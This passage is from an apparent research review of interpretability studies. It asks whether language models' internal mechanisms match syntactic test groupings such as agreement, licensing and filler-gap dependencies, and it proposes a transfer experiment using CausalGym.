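The probe's advantage over probability varied by construction. It was right on 80% to 91% of BLiMP's polarity-item pairs, against 67% to 72% for probability. It did worse than probability on ellipsis (71% to 78%, against 82% to 89%) and slightly worse on reflexives and other pronouns. It was also worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which is desirable in a measure of grammar.

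The probe's scores correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31), and adding probability to the probe did not consistently improve it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models implicitly distinguish, to some extent, between grammatical and likely sentences. That weakens Katzir's objection, but the AUCs are still far from 1. The experiment also does not show that the models use this distinction, because the researchers did not remove it and check whether predictions changed. A model could have learned it simply because text with one mistake tends to contain others, so keeping track of earlier errors helps predict the next word.

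Separate mechanisms for different syntactic rules could all contribute to the signal that lets a single classifier work on most types of error. This signal does not depend on particular units, since probes restricted to random subsets of units also did fairly well, although a probe with about ten carefully chosen units did better. The classifier's success may therefore be consistent with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that no unit responds to everything.

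### The evidence for each syntactic circuit

| Syntactic circuit | Do its suites share a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Supported, but other tests share it too |
| Licensing | Largely contradicted |
| Garden-Path Effects | Untested |
| Gross Syntactic Expectation | Untested |
| Center Embedding | Untested |
| Long-Distance Dependencies | Supported for fillers and gaps, untested for the pseudo-cleft suites |

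The main evidence that the Agreement group matches a mechanism is the high overlap between the units selected with BLiMP's different subject-verb sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that the units they selected with BLiMP overlapped more than chance would predict with those they selected with SyntaxGym's own agreement suites. But the overlap extends to pronouns, which are outside the group, and the three attention heads link agreement across a distractor to filler-gap dependencies.

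Reflexive pronouns provide the strongest evidence that Licensing, which combines reflexives with "any" and "ever", doesn't match a single mechanism. In BLiMP, pairs like "The cats licked themselves" and "\*The cats licked itself" share more units with subject-verb agreement than with sets unrelated to agreement. The smallest Pythia model in CausalGym also scored 72% to 83% on the reflexive tasks but only 38% to 41% on the "ever" tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The next larger model, with 31 million parameters, scored between 84% and 90% on both.

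However, the suites' reflexives involve more than number, because the model also has to find the right antecedent despite a distractor. BLiMP tests this separately, as binding. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that binding, polarity items and filler-gap dependencies relied mostly on units in attention components, while agreement relied mostly on units in the feed-forward components, which process each token separately. So reflexives may belong partly with Agreement and partly with polarity items. Kumon and Yanaka's finding on polarity items also applies less to this group than it first appears to. All four of the group's polarity suites use the same licensing word, "no", so they could share one mechanism even if the eight contexts have different ones.

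None of these studies tested whether the Garden-Path suites share a mechanism. CausalGym includes all six but does not test transfer between them, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues' method needs ungrammatical sentences, which garden-path items lack. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) offers a possible approach. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that are easier to interpret than single units, to trace how a model processes a sentence word by word. There is similarly little evidence on whether the four suites in Gross Syntactic Expectation share a mechanism, since BLiMP has no sets on subordinate clauses.

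Only one result bears on Center Embedding, and it is indirect. Kumon and Yanaka list it among the categories that improved noticeably when they amplified the three heads. BLiMP does not test center embedding, so the result probably comes from SyntaxGym. The gain makes sense, because "the painting that the artist painted" contains a gap after "painted". But the same heads also helped with many other constructions, so the gain does not show that the two suites share a mechanism of their own.

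Long-Distance Dependencies has the best support of the six groups, because both DAS and patching revealed a shared mechanism across filler-gap constructions, although the three heads also seem to help with constructions outside the group. The evidence is weaker for the two suites with extra clauses, since directions learned from one clause transferred poorly to the middle of a longer sentence. Boguraev and colleagues found strong transfer into pseudo-clefts, but their sentences, such as "Who the man liked was", test for a gap. Hu and colleagues' pseudo-cleft suites test whether a noun phrase or a verb phrase follows "was", and a model could use different mechanisms for the two.

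A single experiment could test five of the six groups. CausalGym has templates for 28 tasks from the suites, which make 756 ordered pairs. For each pair, a researcher could learn a direction from one task and use it to swap activations in the other, with new vocabulary and an arbitrary-word control. If the groups match internal mechanisms, transfer should be stronger within them than between them. Center Embedding would need new sentences, because its suites contain no pairs in which both sentences are acceptable.
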